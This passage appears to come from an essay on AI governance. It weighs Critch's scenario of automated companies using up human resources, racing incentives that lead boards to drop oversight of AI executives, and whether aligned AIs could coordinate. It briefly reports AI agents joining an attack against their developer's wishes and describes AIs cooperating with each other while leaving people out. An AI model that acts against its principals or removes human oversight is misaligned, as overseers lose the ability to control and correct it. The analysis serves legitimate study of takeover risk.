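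Critch's 2021 story took the pessimistic side further by describing automated companies that use up the resources people need to live. Several alignment researchers objected that these companies sounded misaligned in the ordinary way. They argued that shareholders don't want to run out of oxygen, so an AI chief executive that served them would explain the danger to its board and work as hard to secure food and air as to build factories. They also found it unclear how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine started with it.

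Critch replied that the boards would give up control gradually. At first, each AI chief executive would consult its board regularly. These meetings would slow the company down, and once some companies had dropped them, other boards would tell their AIs to act without consulting them. An AI might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board might want the whole industry to slow down, but none would want to slow down first.

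This could happen even with perfectly aligned AIs. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both keep their meetings and 2 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Whatever its rival does, a company earns one more by dropping the meetings, so an AI maximizing only its own company's earnings would recommend dropping them. Both companies would then earn 2 instead of 3. Making either AI more loyal would not help, because the companies need an agreement that both will honor.

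The optimists answer that aligned AIs would be good at making such agreements. An AI that served its owner well would notice that both companies were losing out, and could negotiate a deal or help draft a treaty. If it was bad at cooperating, it could help design a successor that was better at it. On this view, solving the single/single problem would also bring about cooperation, so people don't have to solve cooperation separately first.

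Some theory supports this. Critch and Krueger describe how programs that can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate in games like the one above, because each can prove that the other will cooperate. Critch showed this in 2019 for programs that make decisions by proving theorems.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are less hopeful about deals between AIs. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents may fight if each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or if they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. AIs might ease both problems by reading each other's code. But companies may not want to reveal that code, and competition law might prevent them from agreeing to slow down even if they all wanted to.

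Even if AIs solve their coordination problem by reaching an agreement, the number of people who control them could fall to zero. An AI may find other AIs easier to trust than humans because AIs might be able to show each other their code. Critch and Krueger worry that this could leave people out of an economy in which machines cooperate very well.

Critch and the optimists also disagree about how much it would cost a company to look after people. The optimists think it would take only a tiny share of a rich machine economy, so companies that did it would hardly fall behind. Critch accepts this for the long run, but thinks the disadvantage could be much larger early on, when companies are growing fast and trying to overtake each other.

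The answer depends on whether looking after people uses up a company's resources or slows its growth. If a company gives up 1% of its resources each year and otherwise grows as fast as its rivals, it will be about 90% of their size after ten years. If consulting people makes its yearly growth factor 10% lower, it will be only 35% of their size. The optimists are probably right about the cost of food and housing, but Critch has a better case about the delay from waiting for human approval.

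He also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If an AI makes the right decision 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without an error, and practically no chance of making a million. So an AI that seems well aligned to one owner might not be reliable enough to run a large part of the economy unsupervised. This doesn't make disaster inevitable, because most errors would be small and people could correct them.

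The outcome in the story about automated companies seems to require both imperfectly aligned AIs and companies that can't coordinate. Preventing either problem might be enough to avoid it, so someone who accepts much of what both sides say could still ask which problem deserves more work. Critch would rather have additional researchers work on bargaining and cooperation, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI do what they want.

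In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face against OpenAI's wishes, which casts doubt on whether those commercial reasons are enough. The single/single and single/multi problems evidently both still need work. Even if companies solved them, ordinary politics might not be able to handle the rest.

The optimistic view is most plausible when a few controllers can make binding agreements with each other. A single controller has nobody to bargain with, but everyone else has to worry about what that controller wants. If there are many controllers, perfectly loyal AIs may only make each of them better at competing. Whether controllers can keep their promises to each other matters more to this dispute than the number of AI systems.

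### Which conclusions survive?

| Conclusion | What it depends on | After separating the counts |
|---|---|---|
| A singleton can end arms races (Bostrom) | The number of top-level powers | Unchanged |
| A singleton puts all the eggs in one basket (Bostrom) | Shared faults, and how many people can correct the power at the top | Qualified: a multipolar world can share a fault, and voters can correct some singletons |
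| Several superintelligences are safer than one (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein) | The number of independent attempts at alignment, and the share of AIs that must be aligned | Qualified: copies add little. Reversed if most of the AIs must be aligned |
| More AIs make it harder for one to defeat the rest (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein) | The number of independent defences | Qualified: copies may all fall to the same attack |
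| More parties mean a more dangerous race | The number of competing projects | Reversed if the additional parties share control of one project and so have less reason to race |
| A single national project is safer | The number of rivals abroad, and the number of controllers at home | Qualified: it may reduce racing but make a coup easier |
| Aligning each AI with its owner is enough | The number of controllers, and whether they can make binding agreements | Qualified: loyal AIs can still make their owners' conflicts worse |
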